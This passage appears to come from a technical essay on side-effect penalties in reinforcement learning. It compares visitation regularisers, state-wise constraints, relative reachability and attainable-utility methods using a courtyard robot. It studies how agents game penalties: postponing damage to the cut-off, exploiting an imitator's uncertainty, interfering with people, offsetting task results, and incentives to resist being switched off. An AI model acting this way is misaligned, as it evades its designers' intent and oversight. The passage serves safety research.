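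so the divergence that a designer measures on the average can be much lower than that of a typical episode.

With the toy regulariser at λ = 500, a courtyard robot trained on the average distribution crosses the flower bed in 40% of its runs. If the regulariser instead squares the share of time spent in the flower bed in each run, each crossing incurs a penalty of 500 × 0.1² = 5 points. This is more than the 4 points that the shortcut saves, so the robot never crosses.

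In one experiment by Mutti and colleagues, an agent had 12 steps to imitate an expert that spends a third of its time in one state and two thirds in another. The policy optimised for single episodes matched these shares perfectly, while the policy optimised for the average missed them in some episodes. If each step were an independent random draw with the right probabilities, only about 24% of episodes would contain exactly four visits to the first state, as a perfect match requires.

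Mutti and colleagues also prove that the loss from training on the average shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of episodes that the designer evaluates together. The bound is too loose to be much use in practice. For a courtyard of 50 squares with 20-step episodes, and with the sum of absolute differences as the measure, it only falls below the largest possible distance after more than a million episodes. The problem is most serious when n is small, and their example is a robot that trains in a simulator and then has one attempt in the real world.

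Training for single episodes has its own drawbacks, because the best policy may need to remember what it has already done in the episode to compensate for it. The state effectively becomes the whole history, and the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the length of the episode. With four possible moves per step, a 20-step episode has about a trillion possible histories.

Comparing a single run with the average can also penalise harmless variety. If careful robots go round the bed to the left in half of their runs and to the right in the other half, no single run resembles their average. The method of Abdullah and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing two distributions of whole runs, so a run to the left can match the reference's runs to the left.

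### Damage late in an episode, or after it

Suppose that the state records whether the flowers are crushed. Once the robot has crushed them, every later state in the episode includes the damage. How much of the visitation distribution this fills depends on when the damage happens and on where the record ends:

| Step at which the damage happens | 100-step record, undiscounted | Endless record, γ = 0.99 |
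|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 50% | 61% |
| 90 | 10% | 40% |
| 99 | 1% | 37% |
| 150 | 0% | 22% |

With a 100-step limit, if the robot crushes the flowers at step 90, only 10% of the recorded time is spent in damaged states, although the damage is as severe as if it had crushed them at the start. Damage after the cut-off isn't recorded at all. If the regulariser's penalty grows with the share of time spent in damaged states, an agent that stands to gain from the damage does best to delay it until the end.

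*Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small environment with this incentive, called the Last Moment problem. The agent starts in state A, where it can stay for no reward or jump to state B for a reward of 1. State B is a trap that gives a reward of −1 at every later step. The best policy is to stay in A until one step remains and then jump, so that the episode ends before any penalty. An agent that knows how much time is left can learn this policy.

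A regulariser may fail to penalise this jump. Suppose the reference policy always stays in A. If the record lists the state before each action, as the definition of the visitation distribution does, the agent's record contains only A, just like the reference's, so a regulariser that compares states gives no penalty. One that compares state-action pairs can detect the jump, because the reference never jumps. Adding the final state to both records would also reveal the difference.

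Pardo and colleagues saw similar behaviour in a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When they gave it the remaining time as an input, it learned to throw itself forward just before the cut-off, which gained distance but made it fall. In another of their tasks, a car starts in a slow queue, nine places from its exit, and is rewarded only for reaching the exit. Staying in the queue is safe and moves the car forward half the time. Overtaking works 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a collision. If nothing happens in the remaining 10% of attempts, a car that always overtook would crash before the exit in about 65% of runs. The agent that was given the remaining time learned to take more or less risk depending on its distance from the exit and the time left.

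Other harm begins only after the agent has finished. A delivery robot may leave the gate open, so a dog can get in and dig up the bed overnight. To include such effects, a designer can keep the simulator running after the agent's last action, with the agent idle, and add the extra steps to both policies' records. With 100 extra steps, lasting damage at step 90 would fill 55% of the record instead of 10%. This is easy in a simulator that models the dog, but in a real courtyard someone has to come back the next morning to check for damage.

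### Handling the cut-off correctly

Pardo and colleagues distinguish two kinds of time limit. Sometimes the limit is part of the task, as when a courier has to deliver before a shop closes. The agent should then receive the remaining time as an input. Otherwise, it can't distinguish situations that differ only in the time left, and training averages their values.

In other cases, the limit exists only to make training more varied, and the agent will keep running after deployment. Treating the cut-off as a real ending is then a mistake, because the training program ignores everything that would have followed. Their remedy is called partial-episode bootstrapping. When time runs out, the program adds its current estimate of the future return from the last state:

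target value = r, if the environment itself ends the episode

target value = r + γ × estimated value of the next state, otherwise, including at a time-out

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" compares three agents on a grid with one goal worth 50 points and another worth 20, where each move loses the agent 1 point and episodes last three steps. A standard agent heads for the nearest goal even if it can't get there in time. An agent that knows the remaining time stays put when both goals are out of reach. An agent trained with partial-episode bootstrapping heads for the more valuable goal, which is right if the three-step limit applies only in training.

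The same correction fixes the courtyard example. Suppose the limit is 12 steps, the designer has dropped the time-out penalty, and there is no discounting. A robot on the detour has lost 12 points when time runs out, and the program adds −2 for the two steps still to go. A robot that has stood still has also lost 12 points, but the program adds −14 for the 14 steps still to go. The detour now scores −14, the direct route −16 and standing still −26, so the charge of 6 again makes the detour the best option, as it did under the 20-step limit.

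This relies on accurate value estimates for states beyond the cut-off. If every run starts at the first gate and lasts 12 steps, the robot never learns about the end of the detour. Pardo and colleagues recommend starting episodes from varied states. The reference policy needs varied starts too, or its record will lack the same squares. With good estimates, short episodes can be enough. The one-legged robot trained this way on 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps.

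Telling the agent how much time is left makes training more stable, but it is riskier because it lets the agent postpone damage to the last step, as in the Last Moment problem. If the time limit is part of the task itself, the regulariser should therefore take time into account too.

### A target for each time step

A designer can compare the two policies separately at each time step and limit the largest divergence at any step, which gives late damage the same weight as early damage. If every run enters the flower bed at step 99 of 100, the bed makes up 1% of the average distribution but 100% of the distribution at that step. This comparison would also detect the sprinkler that runs past the tenth step, which the average distribution doesn't show.

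Comparing the robot with the reference separately at each time step needs more data, because each run provides only one sample per step. It can also penalise small differences in timing too heavily. A robot that follows the reference's route one step ahead is on a different square at every step, so the total variation is always at its maximum, even though the robot is only slightly faster. The Wasserstein distance would give a smaller penalty, since the two robots are only one square apart. Grouping time steps into longer periods would also help.

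In *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a single target but compare the agent's state distribution with it at every step. They prove that, under certain conditions, the distribution approaches the target and stays there. In practice, they estimate the distribution from a sliding window over the most recent part of a single run, so averaging over many episodes can't hide a bad period.

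They tested the method on a simulated running robot with a speed limit. The ordinary reward favoured running fast. The target put the robot's speed in a band below the limit and kept its body level. Some agents also had a limit on how many steps they could spend above the speed limit. All the agents in the table received the window estimate as an input, and the results are averages over five seeds without sensor noise:

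| Training | Steps above the speed limit per episode | Wasserstein distance from the target speeds |
|---|---|---|
| Neither target nor cost limit | 845 | 1.88 |
| Target only | 406 | 0.81 |
| Cost limit only | 2.2 | 0.30 |
| Target and cost limit | 1.0 | 0.13 |

The target alone roughly halved the speeding, but the robot still broke the limit in about 40% of the steps. Only two of the five runs stayed within the band. The explicit limit removed nearly all the speeding, with or without the target. This suggests that, for a known hazard, it is better to combine the regulariser with a constraint than to rely on a target distribution to balance safety against reward. The forbidden speeds were known in advance, so the experiment doesn't test protection against unforeseen damage.

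### Limiting the worst moment of a run

A limit on total or average cost allows a few very bad steps if the rest of the run is good. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *State-wise Constrained Policy Optimization*, limit the highest cost at any single step instead. Reinforcement learning algorithms work with sums, so they turn this maximum into a sum. The state keeps a record M of the highest cost so far, and each step adds only the amount by which it exceeds that record:

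increase = max(cost of this step − M, 0)

For example, if five steps have costs of 0, 2, 1, 5 and 0, the increases in the highest cost so far are 0, 2, 0, 3 and 0. They add up to 5, the highest cost in the run. The sum has no discounting, so damage at step 90 counts as much as damage at step 5.

For the flower bed, we can set the cost of a step to 1 inside the bed and 0 elsewhere. The highest cost in a run is then 1 if the robot ever enters the bed and 0 otherwise, so its average over runs is the fraction of runs in which the robot enters. Limiting this average to 0.01 means the robot enters the bed in at most 1% of runs, however long they are. A 1% limit on the share of time spent in the bed does not guarantee this.

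Zhao and colleagues tested the method on 14 simulated tasks in which robots had to reach a goal without touching hazards. They set the permitted cost to zero for every safe-learning method. Their method came close to zero violations without losing reward, while the established methods that limit total cost did not.

In a task with a humanoid robot, the method had the lowest cost per step but a higher total cost per episode than several other methods. The robot took more cautious paths around the hazards, so its episodes lasted longer and it had more time to incur costs. A tight time limit would work against this caution, just as it does against the detour.

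The guarantee holds only on average, and Zhao and colleagues note that violations remain possible in deployment. Also, once the robot has stepped into the flower bed, the running maximum M is 1 and further steps there add nothing, so this constraint gives the robot no reason to leave. A designer should therefore also keep a penalty for each step in the bed.

### Penalties large enough to act as constraints

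A simpler option is to make the penalty for known damage so large that no gain can outweigh it. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) examines when an agent trained with such a penalty behaves exactly as if the damage were forbidden. *Viability of Future Actions* (Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues, 2025) summarises the finding that some finite penalty is large enough if a safe policy exists. The size needed depends on the rest of the reward. In the courtyard with a 12-step limit, for example, the penalty for the bed has to exceed the time-out penalty by more than 2 points.

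A penalty's effect depends partly on how early it arrives. A robot on an icy slope above a pond may lose any chance of avoiding the water long before it gets there. If the penalty applies only at the water, discounting makes it smaller at the point where the robot could still have turned back, by a factor of about 150 for a slide of 500 steps with γ = 0.99. If the episode ends during the slide, the robot receives no penalty. Penalising the slope itself avoids both problems, but the designer has to know which slopes lead to the water.

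The right penalty weight also depends on the scale of the damage signal, or cost. In tests on a grid with holes, *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found that the two should be inversely proportional, so a designer who halves the cost of a hole has to double the weight.

Massiani and colleagues show that finite penalties stop being exact when the algorithm also rewards randomness. Many standard algorithms do this by adding a bonus for the entropy of the policy's action probabilities, multiplied by a temperature. The resulting policy gives every action some probability, including harmful ones. If a safe action is worth 5 points more than a harmful one and the temperature is 1, the agent takes the harmful action about 0.7% of the time. An agent that faces this choice 100 times in a run does damage at least once in 49% of runs. With a gap of 10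 points, the share of runs with damage falls to about 0.5%, but doubling the temperature brings it back to 49%. An action-level KL penalty causes the same problem wherever the reference policy sometimes takes the harmful action.

They prove that, above some finite penalty, the agent is safe if it always takes its most probable action after training. The result doesn't hold for a distribution-level regulariser whose best policy mixes routes. With the toy regulariser at λ = 300, the robot crosses the flower bed in two thirds of its runs. If it always took the more probable route, it would cross the flower bed in every run.

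Very large penalties can also make training unstable when a neural network estimates the values, and they encourage excessive caution, especially at high temperatures. In one experiment, Massiani and colleagues penalised a simulated one-legged robot 500 points for falling. At high temperatures, the robot learned to hop forward in some training runs, while in others it stood still and collected only the reward for staying upright.

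### Step budgets for language-model agents

Language-model agents usually have a fixed step limit as well. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, Dupty, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on simulated household tasks with a limit of 50 steps and on online shopping tasks with a limit of 15. Agents often wasted steps repeating actions that had already failed. To discourage this, Dupty and colleagues subtracted 1/40 of the reward for success whenever an observation repeated an earlier one in the same episode.

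The paper's agent repeated itself in 12% of household steps, compared with 45% for an agent trained by an established method, and its episodes averaged 22 steps instead of 32. It completed 94% of the household tasks, compared with a published 87% for the established method.

The paper is about exploration and does not measure side effects, but it gives an example of how a time limit changes the effect of a penalty's weight. In the household tasks, an agent that repeats the same observation until time runs out loses up to 49/40 of the reward for success, more than it could gain by finishing the task. In the shopping tasks, it can lose at most 14/40.

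A penalty for repetition could also encourage side effects. An office agent that reads a customer's record a second time before deleting it would be penalised for the check but not for the deletion, which produces a new observation. A time limit can cause damage if it ends the episode after the agent has deleted the old record but before it has saved the new one. A designer could reserve a few steps at the end of each episode for finishing or undoing such changes, and include the final state of the records in the comparison with the reference.

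## Side effects the regulariser does not detect

A distribution-level regulariser penalises damage only if it makes the agent's state visits differ from those of the reference policy, so it misses damage that the state doesn't record or that the reference policy causes just as often. Some methods instead penalise the loss of options. They detect some of this damage but miss other harm that is visible in the visitation distribution.

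### Damage that the state leaves out

Suppose the careful robot and the new one follow the same path past a vase. The new robot carries two parcels at a time to save trips, and the second parcel knocks the vase over. If the state records only the robot's position, the two visitation distributions are identical, so the regulariser cannot detect the broken vase at any weight λ.

Adding the vase to the state fixes this and makes the damage much easier to detect. With γ = 0.99, one visit to the vase's square at step 50 takes up about 0.6% of discounted time, while a vase that breaks at that step and stays broken is in that condition for about 60% of it. If the reference's share is 0.1% in both cases, the KL divergence is about 0.006 for the visit and 3.5 for the break.

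Listing the objects to record takes less foresight than writing a penalty, since the designer has to include the vase but not decide how bad a break would be. It still fails for objects that nobody lists. If the state instead records everything, for instance with a camera, 20 objects that can each be intact or broken give about a million combinations for every position of the robot, and most of them will be missing from any sample of the reference's visits. Moving shadows would also add to the divergence, much like the spinning fan that Amodei and colleagues describe.

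Coarser features help with this. However, *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that an advanced system may benefit from changing its own features, and the designer would then lose control over how fine they are. As a practical safeguard, people can compare the courtyard before and after some runs, add to the state whatever has changed, and train the agent again.

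### Damage that the reference also does

A robot whose visitation distribution is kept close to that of a group of couriers will share their bad habits. A habit that does no lasting harm among the couriers can become harmful if robots repeat it more often, because a visitation distribution records shares of time, not totals. Suppose couriers make 100 deliveries a day and cut across a lawn in 1% of them. They cross it once a day, and the grass recovers. A fleet of robots with the same visitation distribution makes 1,000 deliveries a day, so it crosses the lawn ten times a day and the grass dies.

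The divergence is zero in this example. To detect the damage, the designer would have to include the lawn's condition in the state and simulate the whole fleet over many days. If someone has anticipated the damage to the lawn, limiting the total number of crossings is simpler.

### References learned from recordings

Many reference policies, including most of those Laidlaw and colleagues used, are networks trained to imitate recorded behaviour. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* why an agent can stay close to such an imitator and still do things that the imitated people never would.

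Training an imitator makes KL(people ‖ imitator) small, which is an average over what the people do. The regulariser then keeps KL(agent ‖ imitator) small. Neither limits KL(agent ‖ people). Suppose couriers never cross the flower bed, and an imitator trained on 1,000 of their runs gives a crossing a 0.1% chance because those runs can't rule one out. The KL divergence from the couriers to the imitator is only 0.001. An agent that crosses the bed in 10% of runs has a divergence of 0.37 from the imitator but an infinite divergence from the couriers.

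The problem is worst in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an idealised imitator that averages over every computable explanation of the recorded behaviour, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. One explanation is that people behave as recorded until some event E and maximise reward from then on. If E has never happened, this fits the recordings as well as the true explanation does, so more recordings don't reduce its relative weight. If its program is 20 bits longer than the true explanation's, its weight is at least about a millionth of the true explanation's. An agent that behaves this way after E then has a total KL divergence of at most about 14 from the imitator, however long it continues.

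The total stays small because the imitator updates on what has already happened. Suppose a gardener puts up a red sign, which the couriers never encountered, and the imitator gives a 0.1% weight to the hypothesis that couriers always cross the bed when there is a red sign. An agent that crosses in 100 runs in a row adds at most log 1,000, or about 6.9, to the divergence, because the first crossings raise the probability the imitator gives to later ones. If the imitator didn't update between runs and gave every crossing a 0.1% chance, the total would be about 690.

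More data helps only by making unprecedented events rarer and more complicated. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as data accumulates, the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

They also tested part of the argument on a language model, Mixtral 8x7B. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, the unmodified model wrote the student's, and the reward was how positive the student's replies sounded. When the agent's total KL divergence from the unmodified model was limited to 20, it learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and each empty reply scored a neutral 0.5. Much of the permitted divergence went on the first few silences, after which the unmodified model also predicted more silence. GPT-3.5 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred the unmodified model's conversations 89% of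 the time. With a limit of 10, the agent fell silent less consistently, and the figure was 85%.

A divergence of 10 corresponds to making something about 22,000 times as likely. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence, so the agent's behaviour was probably farther from that of real teachers than from the model's. The experiment supports the claim that agents can exploit simple patterns in an imitator, although the resulting behaviour was rude rather than dangerous. It does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is itself simple.

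For agents whose state is the full transcript, the KL penalty on visits equals the usual KL penalty, so the argument applies directly. The chi-squared divergence penalises exploiting the imitator's uncertainty more heavily, but its penalty for crossing the bed is still finite, whereas the divergence from the real couriers is infinite. Total variation does worse, since Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent with a limit on it makes an action more likely only if that action maximises expected reward, even when the reference is perfect. If the action with the highest expected reward is harmful, the agent uses all the permitted change to make that action more likely.

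The proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every explanation that is still plausible and assigns each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If couriers never cross the bed under one plausible explanation, crossing has a probability of zero and an infinite penalty. As long as the true explanation is among the plausible ones, any agent within a given KL divergence of this imitator is also within that divergence of the people it imitates.

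The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the agent asks a person for help. These requests become rare over time. However, nobody has found a practical way to compute the imitator. A designer could approximate it by training several imitators and taking the lowest probability for each action. Cohen and colleagues call this a possible first step but are reluctant to endorse it where outcomes could be catastrophic.

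### Penalising lost options

The regulariser can also make the opposite error and penalise harmless or helpful changes. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is rewarded for production and penalised for each kilogram of waste. The controller may choose a reaction that releases a little toxic waste over one that releases a lot of harmless oxygen, and changing the weight of the penalty does not correct this. A penalty on unusual visits has the same defect, because it would discourage a new way of running the plant even if the new way removed carbon dioxide from the air with no drawbacks.

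Widening the reference helps with harmless novelty, but only on routes that some careful robot already takes. Another approach is to measure what the agent has made impossible. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, compare the current state s with a baseline state s′, such as the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing:

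d(s; s′) = average over all states y of max( R(s′; y) − R(s; y), 0 )

In its simplest form, R(s; y) is the highest probability of the agent ever reaching y from s. Suppose the courtyard has 50 squares and the flowers are either intact or crushed, which makes 100 states. From any square of paving, the robot can still reach all 100, so the paving route has no penalty. Once the flowers are crushed, the robot can no longer reach the 50 states with intact flowers, so d is 0.5. The method therefore distinguishes the harmless shortcut from the harmful one, even if every courier tramples the bed.

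Because the penalty averages over all states, each additional broken object adds less to it. If each vase can be intact or broken, each break removes half of the states that were still reachable. One broken vase gives a penalty of 0.5, two give 0.75 and ten give 0.999, so the eleventh adds almost nothing. Krakovna and colleagues suggest weighting states by how much people value them. The exact method also compares every pair of states, so it is impractical outside small grids.

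People may care about effects that leave future options intact (Future of Life Institute, 2018). For example, the cars that blocked the on-ramp in the traffic simulator could have driven off at any time, so every state remained reachable while the drivers behind them waited. A visitation regulariser would detect the blockage.

Attainable utility preservation replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, each with a Q function Qᵢ, and subtract λ times

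Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, do nothing)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, do nothing)

Suppose the robot has two auxiliary goals, watering the flowers and reaching the west gate. If it does nothing now, the first is worth 10 and the second 8. Driving into the flower bed lowers the value of watering to 0 and leaves the value of reaching the gate at 8, so the penalty is λ × 10/18, or about 0.56λ. The penalty counts gains as well as losses, which gives the agent a reason not to disable its off-switch, since staying on would let it achieve more on almost every goal. In small grids, five randomly generated goals were enough to prevent side effects, apparently because the same kinds of damage interfere with many different goals.

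Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli later applied the method to the SafeLife tasks in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, using a single auxiliary goal that a network derived from random exploration. In the task where new patterns keep appearing, the agent earned 111% of an ordinary agent's reward and caused 39% as many side effects. In a task about removing patterns, it avoided only about a quarter of the side effects. At the strongest penalty weight they tried, the agent stopped moving.

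Some side-effect penalties count damage only if it affects the agent's own abilities. Vika (2020) discusses these penalties in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, and Turner comments there that a vase broken on the other side of the planet would never affect the calculation. A visitation regulariser would detect the break if the state recorded the vase. For language-model agents, Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replace the Q functions in such a penalty with scores from other evaluators and adjust the penalty's weight according to observed failures.

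Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, instead reward the agent for goals it could still achieve after the current task. A goal counts only to the extent that an agent that had done nothing could also achieve it. In deterministic environments, this creates the same incentives as relative reachability. They tested the method on a grid where boxes stand between the agent and some coins and can become immovable when pushed against a wall. An ordinary agent misplaced two boxes per episode, while an agent with the exact future-task reward misplaced none. On a larger grid, the exact version ran out of memory, but a neural-network approximation reduced the number of misplaced boxes from three to about one.

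Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) prove in *All's Well That Ends Well* that distance-impact penalties depend only on the final result. One such penalty reduces the agent's reward whenever it moves the world farther from its starting state and restores that reward when the distance falls. A robot that knocks over a flowerpot and puts it back therefore receives no net penalty. The paper reports that these penalties prevented side effects in a range of grids while still letting agents complete their tasks.

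The table shows which penalties would give the robot a worse score for each event than for a careful detour. This assumes that the state includes the flowers and any mud, that the visitation regulariser uses total variation, and that relative reachability does not account for travel time.

| | Visitation regulariser | Relative reachability | Attainable utility | Future tasks | Distance-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
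| Taking a new route over bare paving | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Crushing flowers as often as the reference does | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Crushing flowers at the last step | Slightly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Leaving mud that the robot could clean up | Yes | No | Slightly | Slightly | Yes |
| Standing in a gateway for most of the run | Yes | No | No | No | No |

### Stopping changes that other people make

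A penalty for change can encourage an agent to stop people from changing things, which researchers call interference. In one grid that Krakovna and colleagues used in 2018, a conveyor belt carries sushi towards a hungry person. The agent can reach its goal just as quickly without touching the dish. But when the penalty measured lost options relative to the starting state, agents took the sushi off the belt, because the person eating it would be irreversible. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) similarly reports that agents penalised for departing from the starting state destroyed newly generated patterns to bring the grid closer to its original form.

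Comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes the incentive to stop the person eating the sushi, because the person eats it in that case too. In the future-task experiments, the exact agent interfered in every sushi episode without such a baseline and in none with one.

A visitation regulariser usually avoids interference in the same way, provided the designer runs the reference policy in the present environment. If a gardener cuts flowers for a bouquet, the flowers are also missing from the reference policy's runs, so the robot gains nothing by guarding them. The robot would have a reason to stop the gardener if the target came from a recording made before the gardener started cutting flowers, or if the designer wrote a target by hand in which the bed is always full.

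Chance events create a problem even with a live reference. Suppose passers-by break a flowerpot in 10% of runs, whichever robot is in the courtyard. The new robot breaks the pot in 1% of runs, chosen at random, raising the share with a broken pot from 10% to 10.9%. If the pot always breaks at the start, the KL divergence rises by only about 0.0004, because the breakages by passers-by mask most of the robot's damage. The robot could also return the divergence to zero by preventing passers-by from breaking the pot in an equal number of runs, so the regulariser can reward interference after all.

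Krakovna and colleagues discuss a nearly identical case in the future-task paper, in which a person knocks over a vase 10% of the time. They argue that the agent should be compared with what would have happened in that particular run, not with an average over possible runs. In a simulator, a designer can make this comparison by running both policies with the same random seed, but Krakovna and colleagues see no clear way to make it elsewhere.

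Lindner and colleagues favour comparing averages over comparing single runs. In a chaotic environment, any movement by the agent may eventually change the weather, so a single run soon looks nothing like one in which the agent stood still. A penalty based on the difference between those two runs would discourage the agent from moving at all. Comparing the probabilities of states averages out such differences, and a visitation regulariser does something very similar. Designers with a simulator could use both methods, comparing matched runs for events that involve people and averages for everything else.

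The regulariser does not distinguish who caused the damage, which is sometimes useful. If a penalty excludes whatever people do in response to the agent, the agent has an incentive to act through them, according to a comment on *overcoming clinginess in impact measures*. For example, a robot that parks across the path may force pedestrians to walk through the flower bed. A visitation regulariser would count the crushed flowers as if the robot had driven over them.

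### Undoing the task's own results

An agent may also try to reduce its penalty by reversing what it has just achieved, which is called offsetting. In another grid from the 2018 paper, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase counts as a difference at every later step. Many of the agents took the vase off, collected the reward, and put it back on the belt.

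A visitation regulariser would create the same incentive if its reference policy did nothing, but a reference that does the task removes most of it. If the careful robot saves the vase in 90% of runs, a new robot that saves it every time adds at most log(1/0.9), or about 0.1, to the KL divergence, so it would gain at most about 0.1λ by putting the vase back in some runs. The designer can outweigh this gain by rewarding the robot for every step on which the vase is intact. Krakovna and colleagues recommend such rewards for their own method, but Lindner and colleagues object that the rewards may give an agent a reason to resist being switched off after it has finished.

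Turner and colleagues prevent offsetting with a stepwise baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. However, some offsetting is desirable. In an example from the future-task paper, an agent opens the front door to go shopping, and the wind will knock over a vase if the door stays open. The stepwise baseline penalises the agent for opening the door, whether or not the agent closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, the vase would break if the agent did nothing, so the agent has no reason to go back and close the door.

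In a more serious example from Vika, a car accelerates towards its destination and by default will continue through a red light and hit a pedestrian. The stepwise baseline penalises the acceleration but gives the car no reason to brake. Doing nothing is a poor baseline for a moving car. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2018 that on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the car would not be penalised for spilling coffee that the crash would have spilled anyway.

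Visitation regularisers do better here if the reference is competent, such as a human-like driver who stops at red lights or a careful courier who closes gates. With γ = 0.99, a robot that leaves a gate open from step 14 onwards spends 87% of its discounted time with the gate open, so the regulariser gives it a strong reason to close the gate.

In the comments on Vika's post, Turner suggests combining the two approaches by training a simple policy to replace inaction in the stepwise baseline. In the courtyard, the careful robot's policy could be used for this. The new robot could then take the paving route without penalty, because the route removes none of its options. It would be penalised for leaving the gate open if that put the flowers at risk, because the careful robot would have closed the gate. But the designer would need to know what the careful robot would do in every state that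 the new one reaches, including states where an imitator can only guess.
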